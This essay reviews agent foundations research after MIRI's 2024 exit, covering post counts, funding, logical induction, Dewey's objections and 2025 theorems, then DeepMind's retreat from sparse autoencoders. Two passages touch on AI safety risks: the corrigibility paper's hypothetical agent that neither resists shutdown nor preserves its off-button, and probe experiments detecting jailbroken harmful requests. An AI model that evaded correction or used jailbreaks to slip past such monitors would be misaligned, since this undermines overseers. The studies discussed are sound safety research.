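Most people who write about agent foundations never worked at MIRI, so their output is a better test of whether the exit discouraged others. Forum posts are one way to track it. The figures below come from a hand count of the first 175 posts listed on the LessWrong tag page in September 2026. Points come from readers' votes, and the last column leaves out appeals for funds, event invitations and advertisements for courses, jobs and fellowships.

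| Half-year | All tagged posts | Posts with 30 points or more | The same, without announcements |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2023 | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| July–December 2023 | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| January–June 2024 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| July–December 2024 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| January–June 2025 | 27 | 14 | 11 |
| July–December 2025 | 29 | 15 | 13 |
| January–June 2026 | 35 | 11 | 10 |

MIRI's strategy announcement of January 2024 had little visible effect on the number of substantial posts in the next six months. Only three appeared in the half-year after the team left, compared with an average of 11 in the three half-years before. If such posts arrived at random at that average rate, only about one half-year in 200 would have three or fewer. The number was back to 11 by the first half of 2025 and has stayed near that level.

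Few of the signed posts from the earlier period came from MIRI's own researchers, so their absence can't account for most of the dip. People may have posted less because they were busy rebuilding. Three of the six posts from those months with 30 points or more were Demski's request for funding, his invitation to an event, and Alex Altair's advertisement for a new fellowship. Demski's request has 266 points, the second most among the 175 posts, after one from 2022.

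The dip is weak evidence because the numbers are small, volunteers choose the tags, and the tag page lists more posts after the first 175, which could fill part of the gap. Posts also often come in bursts, for example around conferences, so a quiet half-year is less surprising than the random model implies. The recovery is somewhat firmer evidence because it lasted three half-years. By this measure, at least, MIRI's exit did not cause a lasting fall in other people's work.

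The rapid growth in all tagged posts is less meaningful than it looks. Of the 108 posts counted from 2025 and 2026, 22 had one point or none. One promotes AI for customer service, and several others each propose a complete new framework for alignment. Such posts may show that more people have heard of the subject, or only that long posts have become easier to write.

The same count is almost useless for studying MIRI's earlier decisions. Users probably didn't tag older work consistently, since Garrabrant's 2020 posts on Cartesian frames aren't among the 175. The rise from two posts in 2020 and one in 2021 to nine in 2022 and 30 in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that agent foundations boomed after MIRI's 2017 programme failed. The oldest post in the count dates from April 2018, a year after MIRI first shifted its focus, so there are no posts from before the shift to compare with.

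### Agent foundations as a share of the field

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* covers a longer period, with 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, such as new organisations, publications, grants and public statements, sorted into 18 research directions. The only agent foundations event after 2021 is MIRI's change of mission in 2024, which suggests that the decline began well before the team left. The paper attributes the decline to the success of large neural networks, arguing that donors stopped finding abstract theories of agency convincing once experiments on language models seemed to decide everything.

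The timing is evidence against the June 2024 exit as the main cause, although it could still fit MIRI's decisions of 2018 and 2020. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* warns that the counts depend on how thoroughly someone searched each period, so they are not very reliable. A more thorough search of recent years should have turned up more late events in agent foundations. Yet Orthogonal, a new agent foundations organisation, announced itself in April 2023, and researchers planned a conference on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University for 2025. Both seem to belong in such a list. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also reports that agent foundations is still producing papers, and concludes that research directions that go quiet have seldom died.

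Foundations and strategy had about as many events in 2024–2026 as in 2005–2013, but its share of all events fell from 67 percent to 6 percent because other events became much more common. It accounted for six of the nine events in the first period and about five of the 82 in the last, not counting grants. The first period covers nine years and the last only two and a half. The group also includes forecasting, value learning and general thinking about global risks, so agent foundations is only part of it.

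Interpretability grew especially fast. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about 34 papers in 2020 and 657 in 2025 on mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. If agent foundations had published the same number of papers in both years, its output relative to interpretability would have fallen by a factor of 19 without anyone leaving. A newcomer choosing a subject could still notice the difference, because the larger one has more jobs, supervisors and potential readers.

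### Conferences, fellowships and public money

Agent foundations also had a conference series after MIRI left. Iliad, which supports applied mathematics for alignment, announced a five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon on the mathematics of agency for March 2026. It was the third in the series and had room for about 35 people.

Iliad planned a larger meeting in Berkeley in August 2026, with more than 100 researchers, according to the events listing AI Safety Tracker. Agent foundations was one of its six topics, alongside singular learning theory, computational mechanics, causal incentives, debate and ways of supervising powerful AI. The sizes given for both meetings are the organisers' plans, not attendance figures. The larger meeting shows more interest in theory generally than in MIRI's original problems.

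Newcomers had some other ways into the field. Altair's group, Dovetail, advertised a first fellowship in September 2024 and another in August 2025, and its fellows were giving talks in early 2026. Kosoy offered an online course in learning theory in 2025 and mentorship through PIBBSS in 2026, when she also announced three papers on predicting sequences. A new organisation called AIXI Labs, after Hutter's model of an ideal agent, was announced in July 2026. These efforts are small, and several depend on one person, so another departure could do as much damage as MIRI's.

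Governments now provide a large part of AI safety funding, but it is unclear how much has reached agent foundations. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts about $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute and $74 million from ARIA, a British agency for ambitious research. In 2024 ALTER was very excited about ARIA's new funding for mathematical AI safety. But these totals cover many kinds of safety research, and most of the money could go to evaluations or engineering. Measuring government funding for agent foundations would require sorting the individual grants by topic.

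### Other reasons for a decline

Agent foundations has probably lost share since 2020, and its output may have dipped briefly in 2024. MIRI's exit is only one possible reason, and the others would leave different traces:

| Possible cause | When a decline should begin | What should decline most |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's exit | January or June 2024 | Work close to MIRI's problems |
| Large language models | About 2020 to 2022 | Any theory with little connection to those models |
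| Shorter forecasts | When forecasts change, especially in 2023 | Slow research in every part of the field |
| MIRI's non-publication policy | November 2018 | Public results per MIRI researcher |
| Growth elsewhere | Gradually, as other agendas expand | The share of the field, but not the amount of work |

The number of events in the group stayed roughly level, so its share fell mostly because other areas grew. Language models probably contributed by giving new researchers something they could test in an afternoon. MIRI's non-publication policy would have reduced public work even if its staff were as productive as ever, and it would also have left outsiders with less to build on.

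The effect of shorter forecasts is the hardest to separate from the effect of MIRI's exit, because MIRI gave those forecasts as its reason for leaving. Someone who left agent foundations in 2024 might have copied MIRI or reached the same conclusion independently after seeing GPT-4. Vladimir Nesov disputed the reasoning in an April 2025 post, *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, which has 183 points on LessWrong, the most of any tagged post in the count from the first half of 2025. The votes suggest that many readers still wanted a case for slow research, though they don't show what those readers decided to work on.

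A fair test would compare work close to MIRI's problems with similar theory that never depended on MIRI. Algorithmic information theory, the mathematics behind AIXI, would be a better comparison than singular learning theory. Like agent foundations, it progresses slowly and is mostly unconnected to language models, but it has its own academic base, including a symposium on its uses in AI safety that reached its third edition in 2026. Singular learning theory studies neural networks, so it gained from the same boom that may have hurt agent foundations.

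One would count the people publishing in each area in the two years before June 2024 and the two years after. Let *A* be the number working close to MIRI's problems and *B* the number in the comparison area. The effect of the exit is then roughly

(*A* after / *A* before) / (*B* after / *B* before).

If *A* fell from 40 to 30 while *B* rose from 50 to 60, the result would be 0.75/1.2, or about 0.63, meaning that agent foundations had 37 percent fewer people than expected without the exit. If both fell by a quarter, the result would be 1, and a shared cause, such as shorter forecasts, would better explain the decline. These numbers are invented, and a real comparison would have to allow for people like Appel who moved from one group to another.

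The same data could show whether researchers published less because they lost money or because they lost confidence. If only those who had received a MIRI salary published less, the likely cause would be the loss of money and time, which a grantmaker could fix fairly cheaply. If people MIRI had never paid published less, that would suggest that MIRI's judgment had discouraged them, or that they had lost mentors and readers. Counting newcomers separately would help distinguish these explanations, because people choosing a first research topic have the least work of their own to rely on and the most reason to consider who has just left.

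Yearly citations to *Logical Induction* and *Embedded Agency* would be a useful second check, ideally compared with citations to other theoretical work of the same age and audience. Citations lag behind changes in research, because a paper published in 2025 may cite work its authors read in 2023. Any effect of the team's departure would therefore be clearer in the figures for 2026 and 2027 than in those for 2024.

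## Whether the technical case for agent foundations changed

Judging whether the theorems of agent foundations are true or useful requires examining the results and the objections to them, most of which date from when MIRI still backed the agenda. Counts of posts, grants and citations only measure how much attention the agenda received after MIRI left. Logical induction is the best result to start with because it is probably MIRI's most complete answer to any of the problems it listed in 2014.

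### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) begins with a defect in standard probability theory. The theory requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of anything that implies it. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then every statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", logically implies that it is. The reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it, when the sensible probability before calculating is about 10 percent.

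Garrabrant and colleagues replace the ideal reasoner with an imaginary stock market. Every sentence in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price is the market's probability for the sentence. A theorem prover slowly publishes proofs. Traders buy and sell shares based on the prices. A trader can be any strategy that a computer can write out in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

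A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it occurs under some assignment of true and false that the published proofs have not yet ruled out. A sequence of prices meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no such trader exploits the market.

Traders can correct the prices without understanding the sentences. Suppose a sentence costs 30 cents and its negation costs 50. A trader can buy one share of each for 80 cents, and exactly one of them will pay $1. If the mistake persisted, the trader could make 20 cents a day forever, so in a logical inductor it can't persist.

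A similar argument shows that every price must converge. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, earning at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than the price of one share.

The digits of π work much the same way. If the market kept selling shares in "the *n*th digit is a 7" for 7 cents, a trader who bought one each day would collect $1 on about a tenth of them, for an average profit of 3 cents a share. The price for distant digits therefore approaches 10 cents if no fast method can predict them.

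The market can also handle sentences about its own prices, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the share is too cheap; otherwise, the sentence is false and the share is too expensive. Traders who bought below 50 cents and sold at or above it would leave the market with no stable price. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, which guarantees that a stable price exists.

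They also prove that a computer can produce such a market. Their algorithm has two parts:

- A trading firm combines more and more of the possible traders. It gives each one a limited budget and gives later ones less weight. If any single trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, because it always contains a fixed fraction of that trader and the others can lose only a limited amount.
- A market maker looks at the firm's orders for day *n* and searches for prices at which the firm gains at most 2^(−*n*) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. Over all days, these gains add up to no more than $1.

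The firm therefore cannot exploit the market, and neither can any trader.

The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". The market maker finds its prices by brute force, and the trading firm eventually has to include every polynomial-time trading strategy.

In every logical inductor, however efficient, the price of each theorem approaches $1, but no program can calculate how long this will take. Suppose a program could name, for any theorem and any level below $1, a day after which the theorem's price would stay above that level. One could then test whether any sentence is provable by looking for a proof while also checking whether the price is ever at or below a level after the day named for it. One of the two would always happen, since the price of an unprovable sentence settles somewhere below $1. But logicians proved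 in the 1930s that no general test for provability exists.

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier authors had wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. Their algorithm has the first 12. They designed it for only two of these, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow from the logical induction criterion. The algorithm's confidence in a general law does not always approach certainty as confirming examples accumulate. No computable method can guarantee this and also have beliefs that are consistent in the limit.

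The algorithm also can't choose which questions to spend its computing time on. Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee that it would give sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. Decision theory needs such answers in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent has to consider an action it will not take.

Nobody appears to have overturned any of these theorems, and none of the critics discussed below disputes them. Garrabrant and colleagues also hoped that logical induction would lead to practical methods for reasoning about logical facts. They compared it to Ray Solomonoff's ideal method of prediction, which no computer can run, but whose basic approach of consulting many predictors, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. Ten years later, no widely used method seems to have come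 from logical induction.

### Embedded agency and corrigibility

The other work is harder to assess because much of it consists of questions. The most solid results in *Embedded Agency* are negative, such as the proof that a certain kind of agent will take the $5 bill. These results are correct and rule out some simple designs, but they don't provide a better one.

Some later work provided mathematical definitions. Cartesian frames, which MIRI highlighted in 2020, define ideas such as a "subagent", meaning an agent that is part of another. The framework's theorems can all be true even if the definitions turn out not to be useful, and only further work with the definitions can show whether they are.

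*Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares and three co-authors, gives a clear partial result. It studies an agent with one goal for normal operation and another, shutting down, for when someone presses a button. To stop the agent from caring about the button, the designer gives it a bonus when the button is pressed. If normal operation is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 2, the bonus is 8. The agent then gains nothing by pressing the button or by preventing anyone else from pressing it.

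The agent also has no reason to keep the button working, or to include one in any new agent it builds. The paper showed what this method achieves and where it fails, but left open how to build an agent that actively preserves people's ability to correct it.

### The objections of 2016 and 2017

Open Philanthropy's lukewarm 2016 verdict is less damaging to logical induction than it seems. Four of the five results in the review were about logical uncertainty, but no outside academic reviewed the logical induction result, because MIRI had not written it up and had asked for confidentiality. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, and Paul Christiano reviewed it after seeing a presentation. The one result that impressed the reviewers came from a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Kumar on how a theorem prover can reason about its own logic.

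Opinions of the work's quality rose after the paper came out. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years. One of the main reasons for the grant was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher generally considered outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was so excited about MIRI's research. It remained sceptical that the research was valuable, based on the opinions and arguments of most of its technical advisers, but it now saw a stronger case for a "nontrivial chance" that the work would prove extremely valuable.

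The most detailed objections concern relevance. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) assesses the part of the agenda on world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and trust in one's successors. Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, agreed that theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if nobody could describe what it was doing in a way that justified confidence. But he doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide such a description.

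Dewey put the chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help to build aligned AI at about 20 percent if researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10 percent because he expected other work to succeed without it. He had several reasons:

- He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the obvious candidate, and although two accomplished researchers told him that it inspired them, he thought this was a much weaker claim than MIRI's.
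- Practical systems would have to approximate the theory, and the approximations might lose the properties that made it attractive. One could perhaps describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's method without learning anything about how the network might fail.
- Few AI researchers supported the work, including those who took the dangers seriously.
- Training an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of looked more promising, and it suited existing machine learning.

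The third reason is the weakest, and Dewey gave a counterexample to it. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he attributed to social dynamics and poor communication. He thought AI researchers' lack of interest was more informative, partly because the reviewers seemed to have understood the papers. But a reader pointed out that all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, so they may have shared a blind spot. Another reader replied that one of the four, Christiano, had started out on MIRI's approach and that probably nobody outside MIRI knew its work better.

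Soares replied in the comments, comparing the mistakes he feared to a decision made in the early 1970s about the programming language C. Its designers marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, and this small choice was still causing security holes decades later. Soares thought developers would find it very hard to improvise an understanding of their system's reasoning late in a project, though he did not expect advanced AI to be free of bugs or to come with a proof of safety.

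He also disputed the lesson Dewey drew from AIXI. He argued that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, and that better precedents were the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, which help people choose the right tools and see whether they are making progress. Any system that reasons realistically about the physical world will be uncertain about both facts and logic, so he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful, as Bayesian justifications are in machine learning.

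This reply gives a good reason to look for such a theory, but it doesn't answer Dewey's main objection. Bayes' theorem became established through thousands of applications. Dewey had asked for one application of MIRI's kind of theory, and he said that attempts to produce one would be most likely to make him more confident. He suggested that a theory of logical uncertainty could perhaps help explain how AlphaGo might fail, since AlphaGo has to guess the results of calculations that would take too long to finish.

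Another exchange was about whether Dewey had compared the two approaches fairly. A reader worried that Christiano's approach, which had inspired much of Dewey's preferred alternative, looked better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, and that many of their problems would eventually arise for MIRI too. For example, a logical inductor could be unreliable in much the same way as a trained network. He thought this was a reason to work on the shared problems before decision theory or self-reference.

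Dewey still wanted some of this research to continue because other funders were likely to neglect it, so support would make more difference if it turned out to matter. MIRI seemed to him about the right size. In the discussion of *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a reader quoted a similar argument from August 2017 by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, who thought MIRI's research was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. This argument is compatible with Dewey's 10 percent.

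The dispute continued long after that. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still described the approach as among the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety. The team left MIRI more than two years later.

### What large language models changed

MIRI's original programme, as *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes it, was mainly for people who would design an AI's reasoning. Engineers who build a language model choose the network's structure, training data and rewards, but training produces the reasoning, so they have no obvious place to put a logical inductor. Soares's comparison with C is also somewhat less convincing, although an early decision about how to train a model could still cause problems that are hard to remove later.

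Open Philanthropy's advisers had anticipated this in 2016, and Dewey had too in 2017. He gave MIRI's theory about a 25 percent chance of applying to advanced AI, and much of that chance depended on the possibility that advanced AI would be unlike the systems of 2017.

As an illustration, suppose Dewey considered both kinds of future equally likely, and gave the theory a 10 percent chance of applying to systems like those of 2017 and a 40 percent chance of applying to something different. He didn't publish such a breakdown, but with these figures his overall estimate would be 25 percent. A reader who then became sure that advanced AI would descend from existing neural networks should lower the estimate to 10 percent. Readers could have made this adjustment by 2023 because of the success of language models, without hearing anything from MIRI.

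Language models also made Dewey's preferred alternative, learning from humans, look better. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, and developers then adjust them using people's judgments of their answers. But developers also train models on whether a final answer or a computer program is correct, which can reward reasoning that no person would endorse. Dewey said significant problems with learning from humans would make him more hopeful about MIRI's work, so this kind of training should restore a little of the case for agent foundations.

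Several of the agenda's questions have become less hypothetical. In 2014 an agent facing an exact copy of itself was mostly a philosopher's thought experiment, but companies now run many copies of one model at once. Models help write code and training data for their successors, so it has become a more practical question when one intelligence can trust another. Developers also give models long tasks and access to other software, so it matters more whether a model will accept correction partway through a task.

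This makes the questions more relevant, but not necessarily MIRI's answers. A language model doesn't choose its actions by searching for proofs, as the agent in the five-and-ten problem does, so we can't conclude from the theorem that the model will make the same mistake.

A theory of agency could still help people understand a system they did not design. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair asks how to examine a machine-learning system and tell whether it is, or contains, an agent. A good answer would be useful in safety tests of real models. The success of deep learning is no objection to using the theory this way, because doing so would not require anyone to build AI from first principles.

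People who know the field were still divided in 2026. In the discussion of Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a retrospective on AI alignment, an early contributor to the mathematics of cooperation between programs wrote that agent foundations had little connection to the AIs that companies were developing. The contributor called it an "extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left it to others to decide whether it deserved money or prestige. The doubt about its relevance is more persuasive because it comes from someone who clearly still liked the work.

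### Can anyone solve the problems?

Another participant in the same discussion thought intelligence was probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics without wildly unrealistic simplifications. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, or about life before Darwin. He argued that a subject nobody understands yet looks much like a messy one from outside, although he accepted that some fields remain messy. Someone else added that only a few people had ever seriously tried to find such a theory. These are reasons not to give up in advance, but Ngo's examples come from fields that succeeded, and most of the elegant theories that failed have been forgotten.

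New results are better evidence of whether the technical case changed. Three results from 2025 are on questions close to those in agent foundations, and only one draws directly on MIRI's work.

Altair had asked how to prove that anything able to succeed in many different worlds must build a model of the world it is in. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proves a similar result for agents that can achieve many different goals, including goals with many steps, in a single environment. Such an agent's choices reveal how it expects the environment to respond to its actions.

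In a simplified example, a robot can push a stiff door that opens with probability *p* on each push. Someone tells it to push the door *n* times and make one of two things true: the door opens at most *k* times, or it opens more than *k* times. The robot's first move commits it to one of these. If *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 100, a perfect robot chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 29 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 30. An observer who repeats the instruction for every *k* can find where the robot switches and conclude that *p* is about 0.3.

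The method also works for imperfect robots. If the robot's chance of success is always at least (1 − *δ*) times the best available chance, the error in the estimate of *p* is at most

√[*p*(1 − *p*) / (*n*(1 − *δ*))].

With *δ* = 0.2, this is about 5 percentage points for 100 pushes and half a point for 10,000. Agents that are competent at longer tasks must therefore contain more accurate information about their environment. Richens and colleagues also showed that the result does not hold for agents that care only about the immediate outcome, because they can act perfectly without revealing such a model.

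The theorem depends only on what the agent can do, so it applies to trained systems as well as designed ones, which is an advantage over most of MIRI's results. However, it assumes a fairly simple environment that the agent can observe completely, and it doesn't identify the agent's goals or where in the network the model is. It answers only part of Altair's question, because it covers many goals in one world instead of many worlds. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024), on agents that cope with changes in their environment, is closer to his wording, though neither theorem derives from MIRI's programme.

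An AI may predict the world as people do but use different concepts, which would make it hard to give it a goal in human terms. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concept must be translatable into another's. Wentworth developed this line of work independently, outside MIRI.

A biased coin illustrates their conditions. Two people each watch 2,000 flips, and one of them thinks in terms of the coin's bias. That person can estimate the bias from either the first thousand flips or the second thousand, and once they know it, the first half gives no further information about the second.

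Suppose the other person uses a different concept that also explains everything the two halves have in common. Once that concept is known, the halves are independent. But each half reveals the bias, so if the bias were still uncertain, the first half would provide information about the second. The other person's concept must therefore already determine the bias. The argument is exact if each half reveals the bias perfectly, and Wentworth and Lorell proved that the conclusion holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

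The proof is short and convincing, but it is much less clear how many important concepts meet the theorem's conditions. The bias of a coin does, but "what the operator would want" might not. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions. It is progress on a real part of the value learning problem, though it still needs evidence from neural networks.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), a group mainly at Google that included Marcus Hutter, returned to the first problem on MIRI's list, how to model an agent that is part of its environment. Unlike AIXI, their agent uses one model to predict both its observations and its actions, so it can be uncertain about itself as well as its surroundings. If it meets another agent that seems to run a similar program, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate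 too. Such agents can therefore cooperate in ways that standard theory rules out.

Part of the theory uses reflective oracles, which Christiano and researchers at MIRI introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. It avoids contradictions by answering at random when neither "yes" nor "no" would be consistent. The 2025 work therefore builds partly on MIRI's programme, although people elsewhere carried it out.

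Like logical induction, it describes an ideal that no real computer can run. It also relies on the principle that one should choose an action because it is good news about what somebody else will do, which many decision theorists reject. Still, it gives at least one mathematical answer to what might replace AIXI for an agent that is part of its environment.

None of the three results passes Dewey's test, because none has yet helped anyone fix a problem in an important AI system. But they are evidence that further progress on these questions is possible. Corrigibility remains the largest gap, and it may matter more for safety than the problems that have seen progress.

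### Which objections came from the exits

MIRI first shifted its main effort away from agent foundations in April 2017, a few months before Dewey's essay, and its Agent Foundations team left in June 2024. Most of the serious objections either came before both events or arose independently of them.

| Objection | Earliest source discussed here | What it concerns | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
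| The algorithm is far too slow to use | Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016 | Relevance | Still true; they never intended it for use |
| The work won't help if deep learning leads to powerful AI soon | Open Philanthropy's advisers, 2016 | Relevance | Stronger because of language models |
| No such theory has helped with a real AI system | Dewey, 2017 | Relevance | Apparently still true |
| Other approaches will make it unnecessary | Dewey, 2017 | Relevance | Unsettled |
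| Intelligence is too messy for an elegant theory | A debate under way by 2020 | Solvability | Slightly weaker after the 2025 results |
| Training leaves no reasoning for a designer to specify | New evidence from about 2020 to 2023 | Relevance to design | Strong, but it doesn't apply to theories that describe trained systems |
| The people who knew the work best lost hope in it | MIRI's decisions of 2020 and 2024 | Mostly solvability in time | Rests on the exits alone |

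The success of language models is the most important change since 2017. It made the original plan, in which theory would guide the design of an AI's reasoning, considerably less promising, but it did much less to weaken the case for research on what trained agents have in common. GPT-4 gave people a technical reason to abandon the original plan in 2023. Those who abandoned it in June 2024 because MIRI's leaders had done so learnt only that well-informed people were pessimistic, mostly about whether the work could be finished in time.

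The exits removed one argument for the agenda. Dewey wrote that MIRI's researchers were thoughtful and had a good record, and that their optimism significantly raised the lowest estimate he was willing to give. He thought it would be wrong to give them only a 1 percent chance of being closer to the truth than he was. Anyone who valued agent foundations partly because of the researchers' optimism should value it less now that Soares and Yudkowsky have lost that optimism. This doesn't affect estimates based on the theorems or on Dewey's other arguments.

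## Google DeepMind's turn away from sparse autoencoders and full reverse-engineering

In early 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team deprioritized research on sparse autoencoders, which break a neural network's internal activity into readable parts, because simpler tools had outperformed them. In December it announced that it had also given up the larger goal of reverse-engineering whole networks. The team published experiments that year that others could repeat.

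This was a big change from an earlier progress update, in which Google DeepMind described the team's two main goals as scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing basic science on them.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Many of these numbers respond to several unrelated concepts, probably because the model represents more concepts than each list has numbers.

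A toy network that represents three concepts with two numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose concept A adds (1, 0) to the activations, B adds (−0.5, 0.87) and C adds (−0.5, −0.87). All three affect the first number, so it is hard to tell from that number alone which concepts are present. Even with both numbers, activations of (2, 0) could mean that A is present at strength 2, or that A is present at strength 3 and B and C at strength 1 each, because equal amounts of the three cancel out. If only a few concepts are usually present at once, A alone is the better guess.

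A sparse autoencoder makes such guesses for a real network, where it also has to learn what each concept adds to the activations. Its encoder turns the activations *x* into strengths for a large set of features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder adds the features back together in proportion to their strengths, which gives a reconstruction *x̂*. In one common version, training adjusts both parts to minimise

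‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* × (number of active features).

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and *λ* sets how much each additional active feature adds to the loss. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so afterwards a person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and labels the feature, for example as "mentions of living rooms".

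Researchers hoped that these features would match the concepts the network uses. If they did, researchers could read any set of activations as a short list of concepts, and might notice a plan to deceive without having thought to look for one. But nobody has a list of a network's concepts to compare the features with. Researchers therefore mostly judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed activations from a few features, and an autoencoder could improve on that measure without becoming more useful.

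### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

Smith, Rajamanoharan and six colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already make some practical task easier. They chose the task of detecting harmful user requests.

Smith and colleagues compared two kinds of probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. A linear probe gives every activation a weight and adds up the results. A sparse probe does the same with only a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected sparse probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that depends on a few meaningful concepts is less able to pick up accidental patterns.

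The experiment used Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, with 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 for the main test. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are wordings that trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as counting its words. The main test used disguises that were not in the training prompts, so a probe could not succeed just by recognising ones it had already seen.

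Probes that used a single feature could not fit the training data. Sparse probes with about 20 features fitted it and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Linear probes were almost perfect on both sets. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, to see whether the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The linear probe's score below is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

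| | Training prompts | New prompts of a familiar kind | Prompts of an unfamiliar kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of a linear probe on the original activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Loss from using the reconstruction instead | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same loss after further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The autoencoder's reconstruction was nearly as good as the original on familiar prompts, but it had discarded information that mattered on unfamiliar ones. There, a loss of 0.048 would raise a probe's share of wrongly ranked pairs from at most one in a thousand to about one in twenty.

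The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders because they had helped clean the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. Smith and colleagues removed such differences, which probably also helped the linear probes.

A more basic dispute is over what the experiment tested. Sam Marks, who had used sparse autoencoders in his own research, argued in the comments that even a perfect one might not produce better probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, not whether an autoencoder finds those concepts. Another reader pointed out that a model's concept of harm may differ slightly from the human concept in the data. An autoencoder that found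 the model's concept would then do worse than a probe trained directly on the human one. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request.

These objections are good, and Smith and colleagues partly anticipated them. They could not tell whether the autoencoder had missed the right concepts or whether harmful intent is not a simple combination of the model's concepts. Still, people who monitor a model want to detect harmful requests as humans understand them, and the linear probe did that better and with less compute.

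### Tests on other tasks

A single task could easily have been a poor fit for sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tried 113 yes-or-no tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. They asked whether having sparse probes as an option alongside five standard kinds of classifier would improve results. For each task, they picked the method that scored best on one set of examples, then tested it on another.

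Under ordinary conditions, this procedure picked a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. Adding an option can worsen results because a method is sometimes selected after scoring well by luck, then performs worse on new examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour sparse probes:

- They trained on as few as two examples, and found no average gain from adding sparse probes.
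- They made one of the two answers rare, down to 5 percent of the examples, again with no average gain.
- They randomly flipped up to half of the training labels. Here they compared one sparse probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, and the sparse probe had no meaningful advantage.
- They changed the test examples on eight tasks, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Sparse probes often coped worse than logistic regression.

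The results became more negative as the researchers worked harder on the comparison. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say that promising results repeatedly misled them, then disappeared once they found a strong enough rival method. They also say they "really wanted SAEs to win", which makes the negative result more convincing because they are less likely to have neglected the autoencoders.

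The study is only partly independent of Google DeepMind's. Two of its five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also signed the DeepMind post, and both projects relied mainly on versions of Gemma 2 9B and on Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders. A flaw in that collection could have affected both. Kantamneni and colleagues partly addressed this by reproducing their core results on one of Meta's Llama models with a different collection.

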